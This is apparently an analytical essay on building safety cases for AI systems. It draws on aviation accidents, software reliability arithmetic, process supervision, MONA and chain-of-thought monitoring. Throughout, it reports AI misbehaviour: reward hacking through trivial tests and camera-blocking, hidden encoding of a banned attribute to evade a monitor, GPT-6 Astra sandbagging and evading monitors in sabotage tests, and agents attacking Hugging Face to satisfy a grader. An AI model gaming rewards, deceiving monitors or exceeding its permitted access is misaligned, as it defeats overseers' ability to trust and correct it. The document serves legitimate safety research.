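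A guess about f that looks more cautious can give a much more optimistic answer. Suppose the assurer takes every value of f between 0 and 1 to be equally likely. Before any use, she then expects faulty software to fail on half of its demands, and so to fail almost at once. She would therefore treat a long run without failures as strong evidence that the software has no faults. With p = 0.5, after 1,000 clean demands she would give the software a 99.95% chance of surviving another 1,000, compared with 82.8% in the worst case.

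One safety failure invalidates the argument, because it reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. The assurer never knew f, so has to assume that f might be high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because when a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service until they understand why.

### Where does p come from?

A developer can estimate p from earlier products of the same process. If its last 29 comparable products were all fault-free, it can claim with 95% confidence that the process produces fault-free software at least 90% of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Claiming 99% would take 299 fault-free products, and claiming all but one in a billion would take about 3 billion. Demonstrating a very high p therefore takes an impractical number of products, just as demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an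 impractical number of hours of testing. The developer also cannot be certain that an earlier product has no faults, only that it has run for a long time without showing one.

Alternatively, the developer can estimate how many faults there were before verification and how many the checks catch. Suppose programs of this kind have two dangerous faults on average before verification, with the number varying as it would if faults arose independently, and the checks catch 95% of them. An average of 0.1 then remains, and the chance of having none is

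e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose there are also faults of a kind that the checks can't detect, and that programs have an average of 0.5 of these. The chance of having no faults falls to

e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

The developer's records of caught faults would look the same in both cases. The process therefore avoids the need for a list of failure modes only if p is based on how earlier products performed in use, because a p based on how the checks performed depends on what their designers had thought of.

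### What would "fault-free" mean for a trained model?

Fault-freeness can be defined without a written specification. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets its stated requirements, from perfect software, which meets the requirements it should have had. A safety case for an AI model could define a fault as anything that would lead to one of the case's unacceptable outcomes in the stated context. That definition covers failure modes that nobody has listed.

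It is hard to justify giving p a value above zero. Engineers support claims that software is fault-free by comparing its code with a specification and understanding how the code works. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers lack this understanding of learned models, so they have to rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, which give very low confidence. Experience also makes perfection implausible for many tasks. According to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks typically make one mistake in every 10 to 1,000 classifications, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures.

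A weaker claim is that the model is nearly fault-free. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, call software "quasi-perfect" if its chance of failure is small enough to be practically equivalent to perfection, for instance over the whole life of a fleet. How small that is depends on how much people use the system. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model fails only once in 10 million uses. Over 10,000 uses, such a model has a 99.9% chance of never failing. Over 100 million uses, it would fail about ten times on average, and its chance of never failing is

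(1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005

For a popular AI service, the assurer would need evidence of a failure rate closer to one in 10 billion, and process evidence has never supported such a low rate for a trained model. Frequent updates add to the problem. If each of ten successive versions independently has a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are.

A claim of perfection is more plausible for a small program that checks the model. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analysed a pair of channels in which one is complex and presumed faulty, while the other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. In the systems they have in mind, an accident requires both to fail. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect,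 the system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Engineers can multiply these two numbers, unlike the failure rates of two complex programs, because difficult inputs don't affect whether a program is perfect. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor's doubts about the two numbers may still be related. For example, an assessor who has misjudged the developer may be too optimistic about both. For an AI agent, the simple channel also has to recognise or block the harm, and it is easier to limit a robot's speed than to catch bad advice.

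### Was the process followed?

In September 2004, the voice system at the air traffic control centre in Palmdale, California, shut down when a countdown timer in its software reached zero. Controllers could no longer talk to aircraft above 13,000 feet over southern California and parts of the neighbouring states. The outage disrupted about 800 flights, and at least five times aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The National Research Council reports that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, already knew about the fault. It was distributing a repair and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they had not done so.

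An assurer who read the order but didn't check the restarts would have been misled. Certification can have the same weakness. Under the Common Criteria, a software company typically hires a contractor to write the documents that the evaluators read, and the evaluators can approve a product without understanding in depth how it works.

Aviation relies on closer supervision. The FAA approves experienced engineers at the manufacturers to do much of the checking on its behalf, and they review the software at several stages of development. Rushby acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest, but notes the argument that insiders know their systems better than outsiders do. He worries more about companies that outsource the work to firms that have no safety tradition and use external consultants as the approved engineers.

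AI developers should find it easier than most organizations to show that they carried out a step, because the computers they use for training and testing can log it. But people may not look at the logs. OpenAI, for example, checked its training records for improvised communication only after the Hugging Face attack. The evidence that a developer followed its process should therefore include what staff noticed and what they did about it.

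### A finished process with the wrong hazards

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. According to Rushby, the official Nimrod Review, which Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found the safety case worthless. The review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had listed a fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began, but had rated it improbable.

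Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A function in their flight control software, MCAS, lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. US rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so the lower rating allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor.

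The software did what Boeing had specified, so checking the code more thoroughly against the specification would only have confirmed the dangerous behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to requirements validation, the step in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and call the crashes a typical but egregious example. Errors in that step can originate in the hazard analysis. A process may therefore remove almost all listed faults while every accident comes from something its users left out or misjudged.

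A defender of process evidence could reply that the accident rate for certified aircraft already reflects such mistakes, provided regulators count every crash. This is a good reply for aviation as a whole, which remains very safe. But the rate also depends on the industry's pilots, investigators and cautious designs, and an assurer can apply it to a new aircraft only if that aircraft is similar enough to those already in the record. MCAS gave software a new power over the controls, so the industry's good average was weak evidence that this change was safe.

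In her 2011 critique of safety cases, the engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She wanted analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe. She also questioned whether there was enough evidence to prefer safety cases to more prescriptive regulation. Her warning about bias applies to outcome evidence too, since a team can choose its tests with the same bias.

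Leveson's own methods treat safety as a problem of control. A comment on the blog post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* gives an example. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers can require the system to prevent the state "outside during a thunderstorm" without specifying everything else the device does. This approach suits AI systems whose unacceptable outcomes are easier to list than their failure modes, but analysts still have to recognise the dangerous states.

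### Does a record carry over to stronger models?

The Nimrod's 30-year flying record misled people even though it came from the same type of aircraft. AI developers would have to rely on a less direct record, from earlier and weaker models.

Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally alike, and as Rushby notes, manufacturers introduce major changes in generations 10 or 20 years apart. AI developers aim for each new model to do things that its predecessors couldn't. They also change the training process, so the process that produced the track record may no longer be in use.

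Weak models can also be harmless for reasons unrelated to the process. Suppose a developer's first ten models caused no catastrophe because none was capable of causing one. A careless developer would have had the same record, so it is no evidence of a good process. The record starts to count as evidence of a good process only once the models could have done serious harm and had opportunities to do it.

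The blog post compares this with testing whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Setting off bombs with one tenth and then two tenths of the planned yield doesn't show that the full-sized bomb is safe. According to the post, the relevant danger for AI comes the first time very capable systems can spread, invent new technologies and entrench their own power. Engineers have built devices that worked the first time in conditions they couldn't reproduce, such as a component of the Parker Solar Probe, which flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They relied on detailed models of how the devices worked and checked the predictions against many partial tests. The post argues that nobody can yet do this for AI.

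One commenter replies that developers could still reach high reliability on narrow tasks, for example by making a single model response resist one kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The post's author answers that a car can be just as reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Both points are sound, and they support different safety cases. An earlier model's record is useful evidence about a new model that does the same task with the same tools, if the developer checks what has changed. Developers need that check even on familiar tasks, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. The record is weak evidence about tasks that the earlier model could not attempt.

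### What happens to the failures that escape?

The aviation industry tolerates some failures because it learns from them. Investigators look for the causes of each accident, and regulators and manufacturers use the findings to change later designs and standards. This works because even after a terrible crash, the industry can still correct the fault in other aircraft.

Developers can undo many AI failures and learn from them. If a coding agent submits a bad change that no one has yet used, staff can reverse it and add a test. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking which harms people can recover from, because some are permanent. For example, stolen information can't be made secret again. A catastrophe would be permanent too, and it might also leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

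Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become unacceptable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. If a model gives slightly harmful advice once in 10,000 conversations, this would happen about once every two years at a clinic with 100 conversations a week, but 10,000 times a day on a service with 100 million conversations a day. Correction helps on the larger service only if someone notices the pattern.

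The premise that people can tolerate or correct the failures a process misses is therefore easiest to defend when harm is limited, visible and slow. A developer can make this premise more plausible by releasing a system gradually, keeping it away from irreversible actions and making sure staff can withdraw it. The developer also needs outcome evidence that these measures work, such as RobotCorp's take-down drill.

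### How much should the process count?

In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford compare software with a baby walker, which testers certify by running precisely defined tests on it and measuring the results. Software certifiers have usually examined the development process, and Wassyng and colleagues argue that they should concentrate on the product too. The comparison works best for products whose tests engineers know how to define. It is much easier to design a test for whether a walker tips over than one for every way a general-purpose model might cause harm.

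The National Research Council holds that nobody should declare software dependable because of the method used to build it, and that regulators can't achieve certifiable dependability by mandating particular processes. It calls some claims of extraordinary dependability made on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". The council wants developers to state which properties the system will have in the real world and to provide evidence that others can assess. It still expects every case for dependability to appeal to the process, if only to show that the software in use is the software that engineers tested.

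In 2006, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly proposed the balance between product and process arguments that they later recommended with Hawkins. The main argument shows how evidence about the product addresses its particular hazards. Each important piece of evidence also has a process argument attached, giving reasons to trust that evidence. Habli and Kelly continued this work in *Achieving Integrated Process and Product Safety Arguments* (2007).

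On their approach, good process makes existing outcome evidence more credible but can't replace missing evidence. If no test covers a certain failure, a document showing that competent people ran the other tests doesn't make up for the missing test. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives process evidence a larger role, because p can support a claim about a period of use too long to test. The two approaches are compatible if the assurer accepts p only where a long record of similar products, or a thorough analysis of a simple product, supports it.

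That condition favours small components. The National Research Council concluded that any component with compelling evidence of dependability at a reasonable cost will probably be small by modern standards, and that developers should make each critical property depend on one or a few such components. Because a frontier model isn't small, following this advice would mean making the critical property depend on something simpler than the model, such as a program that controls which actions the model can take.

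## Does supervising an AI's reasoning supply the missing assurance?

Certifiers examine how people build a system. A model that works through a problem in steps also follows a process, and developers can train it by judging those steps rather than only its final answers. Some researchers hope this would make a model safe without anyone having to foresee every harm it might cause. Judging steps does reduce faulty reasoning in mathematics, and one version removed incentives to cheat without anyone having to detect the cheating. But it can also make the model's written reasoning less useful to an assurer who wants to know what the model is doing.

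### Two ways to mark the same answer

Suppose a model has to solve this problem: the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5, so what is the numerator? The model calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and correctly gets 5x = 2(3x − 7). It might finish in any of these ways:

| End of the solution | Signal from outcome supervision | Signal from process supervision |
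|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | Right | Every step is right |
| 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | Wrong | The error is in multiplying out the bracket |
| 5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14 | Right | The error is in multiplying out the bracket |

The last solution contains two sign errors that cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards it as much as the correct solution, so training reinforces the tendencies that produced both errors. When the answer is 7, outcome supervision marks the solution as wrong, and process supervision also marks where it went wrong.

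Outcome supervision is easy here because a computer can compare the answer with a key. Process supervision needs someone who can tell a good step from a bad one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate such judgements, and use it to reward answers or to choose among them.

The same distinction applies to an AI agent, whose steps are actions such as running a command or sending an email. Its outcome might be whether a customer is satisfied a week later.

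### The case for judging steps

*Supervise process, not outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) sets out the safety argument for process supervision on behalf of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One of its examples is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A sensible process is to clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are badly designed or whose participants differ too much from that person, and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without waiting to see whether people who took the advice became healthier.

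People already trust some things on this basis. Although engineers hadn't seen a series of similar telescopes succeed, they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood parts.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's safety argument starts from the difficulty of measuring outcomes. Developers have to use substitutes such as user ratings, which don't fully separate good results from results that only seem good. They expect that a capable enough system trained on such a measure will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the job. If people instead approve each part of the work because they understand its role, training doesn't reward the system for corrupting anything, and nobody has to list the ways it could have done so. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". Like the syringe pump's small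 reservoir, it would limit what the system can do, so safety wouldn't depend on predicting how the system will fail.

It would do so only if acceptable steps add up to an acceptable whole, and complexity makes that harder to check. Suppose each step of a task has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful and getting past the supervisor. If these chances are independent, then over 1,000 steps the probability that at least one harmful step gets through is

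1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Steps that are reasonable on their own may also cause harm together. For example, reading a customer database and sending a file to a supplier may together leak private data. Someone who knows what outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, might predict its failures better than someone who has read thousands of lines describing its process. The first person could also have a computer search for inputs that make the system fail. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

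Outcome feedback works well when someone can specify the outcome. Engineers can score a computer chip's layout by its size and power consumption, while judging each design decision would take detailed expertise. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. A measure that omits unlisted failures is incomplete, so their rule favours process feedback for frontier AI. But the rule is for choosing a training signal, and the better of two signals may still be too weak to support a safety case.

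Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect commercial pressure against their approach. A developer can almost always improve any given score by training all the parts of a system together, but the parts may then no longer have roles that people understand. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, which developers replaced with ones trained end to end. An assurer who accepted a system because people understood its parts would therefore have to check after each update that people still understood them.

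### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. For each problem, the researchers generated 96 solutions and selected one, either by the most common answer or with a reward model.

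| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model for outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions, reward model for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the models gave almost the same number of right answers, but the model trained on final answers was much more likely to reach them by faulty reasoning. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed this difference. In one case, the model got the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

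The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because they come from human checks of 200 correct answers per model, and the raters sometimes disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if only errors found by both raters were counted, and 31.7% if errors found by either were counted.

Surprisingly, a reward model in the same experiment that was trained only on final answers agreed more often with people's judgements of individual steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). When the researchers trained the solver to satisfy this kind of reward model, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. A model can therefore learn a good deal about process from outcome labels, at least in mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that other fields may differ, since an assistant may get better ratings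 from its users by manipulating them.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a larger experiment at OpenAI with harder problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. The model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right, so a solution with ten steps at 99% each scored 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

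This reward model found a right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems when it picked the highest-scoring solution from a large number of candidates. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 candidates per question, the reward model trained on steps chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better than outcome labels in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

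Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, but they didn't test this claim. They trained a model to score solutions and deliberately didn't use its scores to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded for high scores. They also measured success with an answer key. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions favours those that the scoring model overrates, an example of the optimiser's curse. They could catch these errors with the key, but on a task without one they would have had only the inflated scores.

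Accuracy also does not measure the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Most wrong answers in algebra hurt nobody, while a plan to break into a computer network can be harmful even if it contains no errors.

### Step labels that come from outcomes

Having people label reasoning steps is expensive, and researchers have found ways to do without it. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which estimates the quality of a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking the final answers. If eight of ten continuations end correctly, the step might score 0.8, so the step's label is a measure of outcomes.

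A developer that used such labels could truthfully report that it had supervised every step, even if no person had understood or approved any step. An assurer would therefore need to ask who or what had produced the labels. In mathematics, another option is to take the labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. *LeanPRM* does this and uses the labels to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

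Most of an agent's actions have no equivalent of a proof checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether an agent's action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. It adds that a model can learn to game a trained judge of steps, just as it can game a trained judge of outcomes. Judges of steps may also be least reliable on unfamiliar work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that reward models trained to score steps typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

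### Approving plans before anyone sees the results

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a stricter form of process supervision that keeps outcomes out of the approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by combining several actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. If rₜ is the reward at step t and the task has T steps, the agent learns to choose the action at step t that leads to the highest expected value of

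rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

It can therefore learn an early action whose only benefit is that it makes a later reward easier to obtain. MONA works differently:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward, rₜ.
2. An overseer rates how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Call this rating aₜ.
3. Training strengthens the action according to rₜ + aₜ alone.
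4. The agent takes its next action, and later rewards have no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's foresight.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An automated judge rewarded the model for valid and correct tests, but ignored whether they covered difficult cases. The model earned a second reward when its program passed those tests. Suppose the judge gives 1 to both thorough and trivial tests, and the second reward is 0.6 with thorough tests, because the program passes 60% of them, and 1 with trivial tests, because it passes them all. The total is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2.0 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the second reward doesn't count towards writing the tests, so either set earns 1 and training gives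 the model no reason to prefer the trivial set.

The experiment's results largely matched this arithmetic. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The judge ignored coverage in both cases, so MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to recognise it, which is what an assurer needs when some failure modes are unlisted.

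In a second test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan after reading only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the model's decisions. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without that information, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

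The penalty may not have caused what looks like a model learning to evade a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality without mentioning it.

In the third test, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score with two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

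MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the copy's success as the approval rating. The model in training learned to influence the copy, and nationality affected decisions again. Labels like Math-Shepherd's have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out as a source of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid test, also stresses that MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on results. How much dependence is safe is an open problem.

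MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as an answer that flatters the user. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. A model may pursue long, harmful plans for reasons this training didn't create, such as a tendency it acquired earlier. And the method is useful only if no single step can do unacceptable harm by itself, so someone still has to judge what one step could do.

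MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves by their own foresight would probably not have approved it. Because MONA relies on that foresight, its agents will miss some good strategies as well as avoid some bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using it on the systems of January 2025. They thought developers could probably detect and correct those systems' reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That judgement needs revisiting because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to satisfy a grader, and staff failed to stop them in time. However, the published tests used two-step tasks and a toy grid, so they don't show whether MONA would work for agents like those.

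### Is visible reasoning faithful evidence?

An assurer could read a model's reasoning to find out what the model intends, instead of using the reasoning to train it. Most frontier models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers from AI companies, governments and universities, calls reading this text a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

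Part of their argument comes from how most current models work. A Transformer, the usual design, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last can't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If the most dangerous plans need that much reasoning, some of it must appear in the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to, so monitoring it is less dependable there.

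Neither point guarantees that the written reasoning is complete. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps may not represent the reasoning inside the network. A model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning.

Process supervision makes this worse in one respect. When developers reward only final answers, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so it can reveal intentions that don't show in the answer. Models have written in their reasoning that they were about to cheat or commit sabotage. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors that read such reasoning caught misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that saw only actions. Korbak and colleagues also cite the same work for the danger that training on the reasoning itself may make it a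 less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

Bayes' theorem shows what an assurer could lose. Suppose a monitor finds nothing suspicious in 99% of a safe model's sessions and 20% of an unsafe model's. If the assurer begins with even odds, one clean session raises the probability that the model is safe to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

Now suppose the developer trains the model to satisfy the monitor, and the monitor then finds nothing in 90% of an unsafe model's sessions. The same clean result raises the probability only to

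0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

The transcripts would look better than before and be worth much less.

Even if developers don't train the reasoning directly, training the answers to please people can change it, because the same weights produce both. Using a monitor only to find and repair flaws in training tasks could also, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a badly specified reward can itself make a model harder to monitor. The monitor's biggest failures in that study were missed cases of cheating.

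Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of supervising a model's reasoning would improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. A safety case would then need evidence from outside the reasoning to show that the improvement was real.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), the company ran 13 kinds of test in 24 environments and found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Two large training runs had caused no serious decline in monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that much larger ones might.

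Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what it wrote there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred from this that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

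OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But scores on its standard monitorability evaluations also fell, according to Astra's system card (OpenAI's detailed safety document for the model), as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The card calls the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

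Astra behaves better than Sol by OpenAI's other measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That may well be a real improvement, but if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, the drop could also mean that the monitor missed more incidents. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 incidents with one model and 40 of 100 with the next will also report half as many. To tell these cases apart, an assurer would need to know how many incidents the monitor missed, for example by checking a sample of sessions without relying on the reasoning.

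The model's design may also affect how well its reasoning can be monitored. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. A model that can do more calculation before writing anything has less need to write its reasoning down, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force it to reason in text. The safety experts whom Fortune quoted worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They didn't claim that looping had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

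### Process evidence, outcome evidence or neither?

Records of process supervision are process evidence, like records that staff followed a standard, but they are more informative if the method has a known connection to a kind of failure. A developer that used MONA properly could claim, without listing every such plan, that training gave the model no reward for setting up later rewards in ways the overseer didn't approve. But that claim covers only what training rewarded. The safety case would still need evidence about what the finished model does, because the model may have learned harmful behaviour elsewhere or may act differently in situations unlike its training.

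A step judge's scores during training are very little evidence of safety. Training pushes the model to raise them, so they will be high whether it has learned to reason well or only to satisfy the judge.

The reasoning that a finished model writes during tests or in use is outcome evidence, because it comes from the system itself. Its value depends on process evidence that the developer didn't train the reasoning to look harmless, and on tests of how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concluded that robust safety cases based on monitoring a model's reasoning would need significant technical advances.

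A safety case that relied on reading GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning could not simply be reused for Astra, because the drop in monitorability would be a defeater. The developer would have to show that the monitors still caught enough, or rely on something other than the model's own account of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer that notices such a drop during training could also go back to an earlier version of the model.

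## Which safety arguments do not need a list of failures?

The syringe pump's small reservoir rules out an overdose from any single filling, because every route to one needs more of the drug than the reservoir holds. Several proposed safety cases for AI have the same form. They name a condition that every route to an unacceptable outcome requires, then try to show that the condition is absent:

(every route needs C) and (C is absent) ⟹ no route is open

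The set of routes can be open-ended, as long as someone can justify the first premise without checking each route. For the pump, arithmetic is enough. For an AI system, the justification usually depends on another list, which may be shorter than a list of failures but can also be incomplete.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments for advanced AI into four categories. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even if nothing restricted it. A control argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

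Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in that order as their systems become more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three. Feakins and colleagues recount that researchers at AISI later built safety case sketches directly on these categories. These sketches are outlines that rely partly on hypothetical evidence.

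### What the system cannot do

In an inability argument, a red team first lists strategies that users or the system itself might follow to cause the harm. The team then designs "proxy tasks" so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out the strategies. The developer trains the system on those tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, in case it was failing only for lack of training. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the strategies, and argues that this will remain true for as long as people use the system.

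The inability argument covers unlisted strategies only if every strategy needs the tested capability. Suppose a red team lists two ways into a company's network, one that exploits a known software flaw and one that requires finding a new flaw. A model that can't write working code will fail at both, and at any unlisted attack that needs code. But it might still write an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password.

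It is easy to show that a very weak system can't cause a catastrophe, because any route to one takes some basic competence. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the AI systems of 2010 as an example of technology that couldn't. As systems improve, developers have to point to narrower gaps in the systems' abilities, and a capable system may find a way around a narrow gap. Users can also close the gap with scaffolding, extra software that gives the model tools or organises its work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a red team probably won't find the best scaffolding for a task. The team has to argue that it is about as good at finding strategies as the people who might misuse the system. Support for that claim comes from process evidence about the team's skill, time and incentives.

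By 2026, developers could no longer use some inability arguments. After OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, nobody could claim that such agents were unable to attack a real company. Models can also work alone for longer, which gives them more opportunity to get around a missing skill. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme plan from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

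When a model fails a test, the failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, because a model such as GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. Training a model on the proxy tasks makes this harder, and Clymer and colleagues consider a failure after that training strong evidence of inability. But they limit this claim to strategies like those in the training examples, so the developer again needs to know which strategies to include.

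### Looking for intent inside the model

In 2024, Anthropic wrote that the cleanest argument that its models at the time wouldn't cause a catastrophe was probably that they were unable to. It then published three safety case sketches for a future model to which this argument might not apply. In the sketches, the developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, sabotage their work, hide its behaviour until deployment or undermine the systems that oversee it. They can't take its test results at face value because it might be sabotaging the tests.

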